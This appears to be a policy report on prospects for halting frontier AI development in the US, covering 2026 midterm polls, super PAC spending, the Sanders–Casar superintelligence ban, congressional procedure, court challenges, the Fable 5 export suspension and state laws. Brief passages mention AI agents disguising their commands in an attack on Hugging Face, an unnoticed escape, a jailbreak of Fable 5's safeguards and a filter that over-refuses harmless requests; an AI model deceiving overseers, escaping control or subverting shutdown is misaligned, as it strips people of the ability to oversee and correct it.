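Political scientists call the weight an issue carries in people's choices its salience. In the NBC News exit poll at the midterm elections of 3 November 2026, 23 per cent of voters called an issue involving data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33 per cent called it a "major" factor, a total of 56 per cent. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the issue as AI and data centres, whereas Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* mentions only data centres. This difference matters because someone who is angry about an electricity bill and someone who fears human extinction from AI could both have answered "crucial".

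The 56 per cent figure is also less impressive next to the figures for other issues. In a separate survey of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, about a quarter called AI crucial, while 9 in 10 said the cost of living was a crucial or major factor, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). Voters who rate each issue separately can call all of them important. When CBS News (2026) asked voters to pick a single issue in its exit poll, the economy came first and the state of democracy second.

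Data centres are the part of AI that people can see from their homes, and they became a campaign issue. Campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million between January and early September on advertisements that mentioned them, according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026). The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65 per cent opposed data centres in their communities. Asked to explain in their own words, 28 per cent of respondents mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent utility costs. Another 13 per cent expressed a general distrust of AI and its makers, the only one of these reasons that concerned the technology itself.

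Opponents of data centres preferred the local Democrat for the House by 48 per cent to 25. The link remained after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics, but a survey taken at one time cannot show that data centres changed anyone's vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that they did, since most Republicans also opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mostly for Republicans.

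A simpler explanation of the result is that a president's party usually loses seats at midterm elections, prices were rising, and the war with Iran was unpopular. CBS News (2026) calls the election a referendum on Trump. Adam Kovacevich, who heads a technology trade group, told Nazzaro and Frazin that attempts to make it an AI election were "just wish-casting". He has an interest in saying so, but the exit polls mostly support him.

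Politicians, however, act on what they believe moved voters. Casar called the results an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). If enough of his colleagues agree, they will act differently, even if voters were mostly concerned about petrol.

### What campaigners and candidates ask for

Campaign groups disagree about which AI development to stop. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published a statement in October 2025 calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely, and strong public support. ControlAI, which began its lobbying in Britain, presses legislators for binding rules on the most powerful systems and a ban on superintelligence. PauseAI wants a worldwide pause and Irreplaceable wants a freeze,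 and both proposals go further because they would stop frontier training itself. Irreplaceable started a campaign in early December 2026 with a budget of at least $1 million. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press that the freeze would give Congress, which moves slowly, time to write good legislation, so in practice he too is describing a pause.

A person could sign the institute's statement and still oppose Irreplaceable's freeze, so signatures and marches for one demand are weak evidence of support for another.

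Some candidates took up these demands. William Lawrence, newly elected to the House from Michigan, built his campaign on opposition to local data centres and also called for a pause on AI development, according to Crowell & Moring. Abdul El-Sayed, the state's new senator, proposes to ban superintelligence and any AI that designs more capable AI, and to set up an independent safety agency. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and is now entering the House, proposes safety standards, outside checks, fines and whistleblower protection, all meant for an industry that keeps operating.

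Wiener's list is closer to the agenda of the new Congress. The Associated Press names safety standards, independent evaluation and mandatory incident reports among the leading proposals, and says legislators have not agreed on which proposals to include in a final law. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. Lau and colleagues report that the caucus aims to curb AI's dangers without sacrificing American leadership. A halt would sacrifice some of that leadership unless other countries stopped too.

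### What the AI money bought

Two networks of super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on federal elections, fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future began in August 2025 and copied Fairshake, a committee set up by the cryptocurrency industry that, according to The Argument, paid for advertisements against anyone who opposed cryptocurrency. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First in response to Leading the Future. The spending and results below come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the sums raised by September come from Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*.

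| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal rules in place of state laws | Stricter regulation |
| Raised | $125 million, from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, the founders of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others | $80 million, half of it from Anthropic |
| Spent | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |
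| Primary of Alex Bores | $8 million against him | $15 million for him |

Leading the Future's success rate of 85 per cent is weak evidence of its power, because many of its candidates held safe seats and would have won without it. It lost most of the competitive races it spent money on, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. In South Carolina, it and an allied committee spent more than $4 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points in 2024. But The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that the largest Republican fund spent over $558 million and lost all five of its most expensive races. Industry money may have done badly in November mainly because it backed Republicans in a bad year for them.

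The Bores race is harder to interpret. Bores wrote New York's AI safety law and was far from the front of a crowded Democratic field when Leading the Future made him its first target. Weeks later, Weigel (2025), in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought the attack had given Bores a boost. But he lost in June 2026, with nearly twice as much AI money spent for him as against him. The result could be taken as a sign of industry power or of $15 million wasted, and Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) warns against the simple version. Leading the Future's victory also came with setbacks, as OpenAI employees protested and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

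After that, both networks mostly avoided open fights. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending went to contested general elections, according to The Intercept's analysis of federal records (summarised in HR NEWS, 2026, *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*).

Many of the advertisements didn't mention AI at all. Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reports that one praised an Oregon Democrat for standing up to drug companies. A win bought this way doesn't show what voters think of AI policy, since they may not have known it was at stake. But the winner knows who paid, and so does every colleague who might face similar spending. NDTV Profit points out that access to legislators is most useful for blocking or diluting a bill, which is much easier than passing one. A donor can therefore lose half its races and still get what it wants, and the election results won't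 show it. However, Byron Donalds, the incoming governor of Florida, accepted more than $2 million worth of advertising from Leading the Future and then came out for state AI rules that its funders oppose.

None of this money tested support for a halt. The two networks disagree about how to regulate an industry that both want to grow, and Public First's largest donor trains frontier models. Guardrails Alliance, a smaller committee with labour backing, spent more than $1 million against two candidates who lost, but it also campaigns for tougher rules rather than a halt. Advocates of a halt have popular sympathy and a campaign, Irreplaceable, with a budget in the millions at most, but they have not yet shown that they can defeat a candidate.

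### From broad worry to a narrow demand

Legislators can respond to voters' worries about AI in many ways short of a halt. They can make data centres pay for their own electricity, provide retraining for workers or keep children away from chatbots. These laws would bring real gains to the people who asked for them, and frontier training could continue. As Congress deals with more of these worries, voters have less anger left to put into a campaign against training itself.

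A halt would also hurt the economy, which voters care about more. Spending on AI has been the main driver of American growth, and Trump's adviser David Sacks warned in November 2025 that a reversal could cause a recession. He was defending his own policy, and nobody has shown how large the damage would be. Even so, voters who had just punished a government for rising prices might have little patience with one whose policy took away their jobs or savings. Half of Americans say AI is good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH. In the Gallup and Fox polls, 80 per cent still supported caution when the question mentioned a drawback, but the drawbacks were slower progress and a weaker position against China, which are easier to accept in an interview than a lost job.

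Politicians could also respond to public concern with a weak law. About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and a campaign could present a requirement that companies report incidents or maintain an off switch as doing that. Voters sometimes see through such gestures. In 2026 Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, announced a stop to new data centre permits. An advocacy group found that the state was still issuing some, and his opponent attacked the pause as one "in name only" and won. But voters can't see a training run exceed a legal limit the way they can see a data centre being built nearby, so they would depend on inspectors or whistleblowers to learn that a law had failed.

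Supporters of a halt can answer that few causes have needed a majority who cared about the same thing. National Prohibition won in 1919 with the help of churches, employers who wanted sober workers and women who wanted sober husbands. Weigel found the beginnings of a similar alliance on AI in 2025, among child-safety groups, religious conservatives and workers. Low salience also helps. If most people favour caution but vote on other issues, legislators who already fear AI can support a pause at little political risk, and a small organised group can push them to do it. Aroneanu expects the "let it rip" position to collapse suddenly once it starts to weaken.

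A coalition can reasonably hope to get a halt passed into law, provided its partners keep supporting the halt after they have got what they wanted. Keeping the law in force is harder. The states repealed Prohibition in 1933, after its harms had become clear and many of its early supporters had changed their minds. A pause could also be repealed if voters blamed it for unemployment, although it needs to last only as long as the safety work takes.

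## Getting a ban through the United States Congress

The most ambitious proposal before Congress for a pause on AI development is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on 23 September 2026. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* (Landes, 2026) lists it as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, and reports that both were in committee after the midterms. They will lapse when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the sponsors will then have to reintroduce the bill in a Congress that Democrats control.

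### What the bill would stop and what it would license

The permanent ban covers two kinds of system. The first is AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", according to the sponsors' press release, which appears in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. The sponsors' summary of the bill sets a lower bar, "match or exceed". The second is AI capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. A system that was extremely good at hacking and persuasion might meet this second definition even if it was poor at most other things. But a prosecutor would have to prove that the system could destroy or disempower humanity without letting it do so.

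Nobody has shown that either kind of system exists, so the ban alone would probably not stop any training run on the day it took effect. The pause would stop training runs that day because it would start at once, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). It would last until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules.

Any estimate of how long that would take is a guess. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it mostly absorbed existing agencies. An AI department would have to recruit most of its experts. Federal safety rules also often take more than a year, because agencies must publish a draft and respond to comments. A pause of one or two years seems plausible.

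The president would have a good deal of control over the department, since he nominates its secretary and his administration hires its staff. A president who disliked the pause could quickly staff the department with people who would write weak rules. Neglecting the department would prolong the pause.

After the pause ended, mostly a licensing system would remain. Any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department, Stan reports. It would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). A company with an approved plan could train a model far larger than any today, as long as the model fell short of superintelligence. Whether the system halted development would depend on the department, which could reject every plan or approve them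 all.

It is unclear whether the bill bans AI systems with certain capabilities or treats those capabilities as warning signs. Casar says it bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans or to modify their own functions. Stan, working from the sponsors' summary, describes self-modification as a warning sign. Some of the agents in July's attack on Hugging Face disguised their commands, so a ban on any model that can deceive people might cover products already on sale, despite what Casar has promised about ChatGPT. If deception is only a warning sign, regulators would examine the model and perhaps order changes. There is some support for this milder reading in the press release, under which the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such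 as subverting shutdown commands.

| Provision | Effect on development | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Halts work on systems that meet the definition | Permanent |
| Pause at 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Halts frontier training | Until the department has staff and rules |
| Precursor characteristics | Either bans some models or triggers closer scrutiny | Permanent |
| Charter and pre-development plans | Licenses training | Permanent |
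| Approval before deployment | Licenses release | Permanent |
| Orders to disconnect, modify or disable a system | Stops one system at a time | As needed |

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that prison terms of up to 20 years could apply to company decision-makers and unaffiliated individuals who recklessly broke the law. In criminal law, people act recklessly when they ignore a serious risk they know about. That standard suits AI development because an executive can't know beforehand how capable a model will be but may well have read a warning from the safety team. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, along with the assets and intellectual property involved in the violation. The sponsors call this a "corporate death penalty" and compare the prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

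### Narrower bills

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, would let the commerce secretary suspend development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", but would not halt anything when it became law. Whether it ever stopped a training run would depend on who held that office. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers have criticised the present secretary, Howard Lutnick, for not acting sooner against Megaspeed, a data-centre company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

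The word "imminent" is also a problem. In July, OpenAI noticed unusual activity six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, so a secretary who relied on OpenAI for warning would have learned of the danger too late to suspend anything. But the power would outlast this administration, and a later secretary might use it readily.

Trahan is rewriting the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not yet agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that the new version expands incident reporting and adds disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. The Sanders and Casar bill would forbid at least some of that work, while Trahan's would allow it if companies told the government and accepted audits.

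Some Republicans already support compulsory testing. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), from Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days. Its text, as reproduced on Congress.wiki, forbids anyone to deploy an advanced system without complying, and sets a fine of at least $1 million for each day of violation. A year of violations would cost a company at least $365 million, which is small in an industry investing hundreds of billions. Companies would have to cooperate with the tests to release a system, but the bill would not stop them from training one.

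In March, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also announced the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres but let them keep training in the ones they have. Unlike the later bill, it would stay in force until Congress passes comprehensive AI legislation that "expressly terminates" the moratorium, according to the text quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. No president could end the moratorium by appointing compliant officials, but 41 senators could prolong it for years by blocking the replacement legislation, even if everyone else thought it had served its purpose.

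### From committee to the president's desk

Most bills die in committee, usually because the chair never schedules a vote. Hawley's went to the Senate Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, and Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists no later action. A bill that creates a department faces a further difficulty because it affects the work of many committees. According to Congress Docket's *American Artificial Intelligence Leadership and Uniformity Act* (2025), a bill to temporarily override some state AI laws went to twelve House committees, even though it proposed no new department.

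Party leaders could set up a single panel for AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the next speaker of the House, declined in October to rule one out. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against it to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not given his view on the idea.

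If a chair refuses to act, 218 members can force a House vote by signing a discharge petition. The Democrats have enough members to do this, but many would have to defy their own leaders.

On 1 December 2026, Lau and colleagues put the new House at 259 or more Democrats to 173 Republicans, with three of its 435 seats unassigned, and the Senate at 56 to 44. Passing a bill takes a simple majority in each chamber, but opponents in the Senate can prolong debate indefinitely (a filibuster) unless 60 senators vote to end it. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of those voting in each chamber. The table shows how many extra votes supporters would need from Republicans, assuming that everyone votes and excluding the three unassigned seats.

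| Stage | Votes needed | Extra votes if every Democrat votes yes | Extra votes if one Democrat in ten votes no |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 0 | 0 |
| Ending Senate debate | 60 | 4 | 10 |
| Senate passage | 51 | 0 | 1 |
| House override | 290 | 31 | 57 |
| Senate override | 67 | 11 | 17 |

If the Democrats won all three remaining House seats, they would be 28 votes short of an override instead of 31. They would still need about one in six House Republicans and a quarter of Senate Republicans.

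It is optimistic to assume that every Democrat in Congress would support a ban. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass in the old Congress, where members had struggled to agree even on much milder rules. Representative Ro Khanna, a progressive who might be expected to support a ban, responded to the summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, by asking for an agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards". The Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns on these risks, praised the sponsors but called for a "more measured approach". However, several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a member of OpenAI's safety staff. Their support weakens the claim that only people who don't understand the technology want a ban, but it doesn't add to the bill's votes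 in Congress.

Senate Democrats could remove the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, as earlier majorities did for nominations in 2013 and 2017. They could lose five of their own votes and still have 51. But in 2022, two Democratic senators were enough to stop the party from weakening the rule to pass a voting-rights bill. Abolishing the rule in 2027 would also do little for a halt, because Trump could still veto the bill, and it would let a future majority repeal the halt with 51 votes.

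Trump would almost certainly veto a general pause. "We will only encourage superintelligence," he told the United Nations in September, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. The remark is weaker evidence about a narrow ban on superintelligence than it seems, because in the same speech he adopted "super intelligence" as his new name for AI in general and, in the outlet's judgement, didn't know the word had a technical meaning. But he also said he would not "stifle" the industry's growth, and he describes AI as a race the United States must win. He could change his mind after a disaster. Without one, the new Congress can pass a halt only if many Republicans vote against him.

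They have been willing to oppose him on chips. After Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia and returned, members of both parties pushed to add export controls to the annual defence bill. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban selling China the most advanced chips or giving it remote access to them. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker, and Jeffries both support including chip restrictions. Republicans can vote for these measures as a way to beat China, which is also the reason many of them give for rejecting a halt.

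### Bills that are hard to veto

Supporters can also attach a measure to a larger bill that the president needs, such as the defence bill that Congress passes every year. In December 2020 Trump vetoed that year's bill, partly because it left in place the law that shields internet platforms from many lawsuits. The House overrode him by 322 votes to 87 and the Senate by 81 to 13. The bill contained the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, so Congress has already passed an AI law over Trump's veto, though that law only coordinated research and was barely contested.

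The Republicans who overrode him wanted the rest of the defence bill. If Democrats had added a halt on frontier AI, many of those Republicans would have voted no, and party leaders would probably have dropped the halt to save the bill. In December 2025, leaders left a proposal to override state AI laws out of that year's defence bill after strong opposition. A defence bill works best for measures that most members accept but that Congress has no time to pass separately. It could carry the chip restrictions, rules for tracking exported chips, tests for models that the armed forces buy, and perhaps compulsory incident reports. Chip tracking would also help a future government enforce a halt.

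Congress could use spending bills to restrict frontier AI in two ways. It often adds clauses that forbid agencies to spend their money on a given purpose. Such a clause could stop the government from buying models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which would hurt the developers' business but leave their training legal, and it would normally expire with the year's funding. Congress can also attach an entire law to a spending package. In April 2024 it added the TikTok law, which banned the video app unless its Chinese parent company sold it, to a package of foreign aid. Congress could pass a halt the same way, but President Biden supported the TikTok law and signed it within a day, whereas Trump could veto a package that contained a halt. If that package also funded the government, each party would blame the other for the resulting shutdown.

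A third procedure, budget reconciliation, needs only 51 votes in the Senate. Its rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, which would rule out a prohibition with prison terms. A tax on very large training runs might qualify. A high enough tax could discourage some training, though a rich company might pay it and continue. The bill would still need Trump's signature.

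All these devices save time or get round the filibuster. None of them lowers the two-thirds needed for an override.

### What the two parties could trade

The libertarian Cato Institute sees the veto as an opportunity. Londono (2026) argues in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that members who want heavy-handed regulation will have to pass something that an administration with a light-touch policy can accept, so the likely result is a modest law that addresses the main concerns without sacrificing innovation. This is a persuasive forecast of what can become law before the next president takes office in January 2029, but it doesn't establish that such a law would be enough. If training more capable models is itself the danger, a law that doesn't restrict training won't address the main concern.

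Instead of compromising, Democrats can also pass a strong bill in the House, let Senate Republicans block it or Trump veto it, and campaign on it in 2028. Several possible presidential candidates published AI plans in September, the Los Angeles Times reports, so the party may prefer campaigning on a popular bill to passing a weak one. Advocates of a halt could accept the two-year delay if they think the danger is years away, but less easily if they think it is close.

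A compromise would most likely involve preemption, which means federal law overriding state law. AI companies dislike following different rules in different states, and Leading the Future, their main super PAC network, wants light federal rules instead. Democrats could offer preemption in exchange for mandatory testing or a power to suspend development. Preemption has little support on its own. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove from Trump's tax bill a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws.

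Trahan's new version of the FRONTIER Act offers less, since it would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal one. States could pass stricter ones, so companies would still face different rules across the country. This may be one reason Obernolte has held back, though the new audit requirements could be another. The bill will need Republicans like him, and broader preemption would be an obvious way to attract them.

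The exchange would be risky for supporters of a halt, because they would give up state laws that already bind companies for a federal power that the administration might never use. A safer bargain would preempt state law only after federal inspectors had started work, or only for a few years. Industry would value that less and would probably concede less in return.

### In court

Companies would challenge a halt on the day it took effect and ask a judge to suspend it while the case continued. Congress clearly has power over interstate business, and in 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that this power let it ban even cannabis grown at home for personal use. The serious objections concern free speech, property and the powers that Congress would give the new department.

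A company could object on free speech grounds, arguing that it gathers text, turns it into a model and publishes the result, much as a publisher makes an encyclopedia. A federal appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, and the Supreme Court has said that creating and distributing information is speech. The government would reply that a limit on operations applies equally to every model, regardless of its purpose or the opinions it expresses. When a law restricts conduct for reasons unrelated to the conduct's message, courts usually ask whether the law serves an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. The Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law on that basis in January 2025, even though 170 million Americans used the app. It gave weight to the government's warnings about national security, and a court might do the same for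 AI.

On this reasoning, the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold is easier to defend than the rules about precursor characteristics, because officials have to judge what a model writes to decide whether it deceives people. Limits on publishing research, which some advocates of a halt also want, would be even harder to defend.

The property objection comes from the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property. A developer could argue that the pause had made its chips and unfinished models worthless. But the chips could still run existing models for paying customers, and courts have often upheld temporary restrictions. In 2002 the Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking, even though the landowners could build nothing while it lasted. An order to destroy a finished model would give its owner a stronger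 claim. Even then, the usual remedy is payment, so a successful lawsuit might cost the government a great deal of money without allowing training to resume.

Some bills are more open than others to the objection that they delegate too much power to an agency. Congress may let an agency fill in the details of a law if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide it. The Supreme Court applied this test leniently in 1991, when it let the attorney general temporarily add drugs to the list of banned substances, with prison for people who sold them. A department that revised a training threshold every year would be using a similar power. In 2025 the court again declined to tighten the test, although several justices have wanted to. Since 2022, however, it has also required clear authority from Congress before an agency decides a question of vast economic importance. Under the Sanders and Casar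 bill, Congress itself would order the pause. A commerce secretary who used the FRONTIER Act to stop the whole industry would have a weaker legal case, because the power seems designed for an emergency at one company.

Vague wording is a separate danger, because a criminal law must make clear what it forbids. A count of operations easily meets that standard, but "exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains" may not, at least until the department publishes tests for it. The recklessness requirement would help the government here because it would protect executives who made an honest mistake. Since 2024, judges have also had to interpret statutes without deferring to an agency, so a judge could end up deciding what superintelligence means.

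These arguments would probably weaken or delay parts of a halt rather than defeat all of it, unless the justices changed their approach. The courts could resolve them quickly, as the TikTok case reached its final ruling less than nine months after the law passed.

The president can still decline to enforce a law that has survived Congress and the courts. Trump took office three days after the TikTok ruling and held off enforcement for about a year while he arranged a sale. If he did the same with a training ban, companies would have to decide how far to trust him. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring federal charges, so the Justice Department under a different president could charge an executive in 2029 for training a forbidden model in 2027. The executive could face up to 20 years in prison unless Trump had pardoned him first.

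## What presidents, states and companies can do without Congress

Congress is unlikely to pass a halt over Trump's veto before January 2029, but others can restrain AI developers. Presidents can use their powers under older laws, states can pass their own laws, towns can refuse to host data centres, and companies can stop work voluntarily. All of this happened in 2026. To replace an act of Congress, any of these measures would have to stop training, bind every developer and last long enough to matter.

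### What the executive branch can order

An executive order can instruct federal agencies, but it cannot give them powers that Congress has not granted. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, tells several departments to design a voluntary scheme for testing new frontier models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models have cyber skills advanced enough to need attention. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they share it with other trusted partners. An earlier draft proposed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after the industry objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

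The order's section on frontier models expressly does not authorise a compulsory licence or advance clearance for developing or releasing them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* therefore describes the scheme as voluntary oversight that stops short of licensing. An official could not rely on this order to halt a training run. But another section preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used some of that authority to make Anthropic withdraw two models.

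Most of those other laws let the government hurt a developer without stopping its training. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and in 2021 it made the photo company Everalbum delete face-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent. Agencies can also stop buying from a company. In 2026 the Pentagon tried to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls that step legally dubious in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026).

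In 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industry and national defence, to make developers report training runs above 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The requirement gave the government no power to forbid a run, and President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office. A president might try to go further by using emergency powers, but these raise legal and moral problems of their own.

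### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it disabled both models for everyone.

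The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Rozenshtein quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that the government first asked Anthropic to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. The two sides disagree about how serious the fault was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that the workaround opened up the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic replies that it exposed only routine defensive work. Every older model Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of an attack.

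Anthropic has an obvious interest in this version, but other researchers can check it by running the same prompts on those models. The government's letter gave no details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), and outsiders have had less to test in the government's account.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments. It has sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, but Rozenshtein says nobody had enforced export controls on access to an AI model before.

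Whether the letter was lawful depends on whether answering a foreigner's question is an export. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable 5 user receives answers but never sees the model's weights or code, and that Commerce has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The government could respond that a foreign developer might copy much of a model's ability by asking it a vast number of questions and training another model on the answers. But the rules do not treat sharing a program's machine-readable form as a release, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the original code from it.

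The letter also cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from certain countries, such as Russia and China, yet it cut off foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein finds it plausible, but he notes that the House had passed a bill in January to bring remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

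A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government began easing the controls before any court settled the question. It let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after 18 days. Customers got Fable 5 back the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change in a post on X, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). By then, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful models, faster warnings about misuse and computing power for joint research.

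The United States government therefore took only hours to stop people from using a frontier model. But its order withdrew two finished products without limiting Anthropic's training of new ones, which is almost the reverse of a halt to development. Anthropic's other models stayed on sale, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to restrict other companies' models with comparable cyber skills.

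A later administration could use the same kind of letter against a model that was still in training. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case of technology that export law covers, so foreign employees would need a licence to work with them. This would badly slow a company that relies on foreign researchers, but its American citizens and permanent residents could carry on. A president could also withdraw one new model after another. Anthropic warned that the standard used against Fable 5, if applied to everyone, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Companies that couldn't sell new models would have less money and less reason to train them. But this would require a president who wants a slowdown and judges who accept a very broad meaning of "export".

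It also gives one department a lot of power. Days before the letter arrived, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had proposed letting the government block dangerous releases, with protections against favouritism. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. Even people who want AI development to stop have reason to worry about a process that can look like revenge on one developer, because competitors may conclude that they need better political connections rather than safer models.

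### The White House accord

The administration has otherwise preferred to ask companies to cooperate. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the administration wanted OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, and that the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

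The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as their designers intended. They also agreed to try to keep their tools from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Associated Press adds that the accord covers internal controls and a committee of each company's board. None of these promises is legally enforceable, and none limits training. An auditor could find that a model behaves as intended while its developer trains one ten times larger. Good audits might still uncover the kind of escape that OpenAI was slow to notice in July, and a future regulator could use the results.

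Five days later Trump created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026), the force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to recommend what role the government should play, including how the government could respond better to AI incidents under existing law. Clayton seems unlikely to recommend a halt, because he has said that "the risk of not being first is high". He might recommend compulsory incident reports, from which Congress could at least learn how often developers lose control of their systems.

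### What state AI laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It covers developers who train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and places its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who report safety concerns, and the attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for each violation.

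New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has much the same requirements but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version legislators passed in 2025 would also have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed this ban. Other state laws deal with particular uses of AI and hardly affect frontier training. In Illinois, for example, employers may not use AI in ways that discriminate, and nobody may offer AI as a substitute for a therapist.

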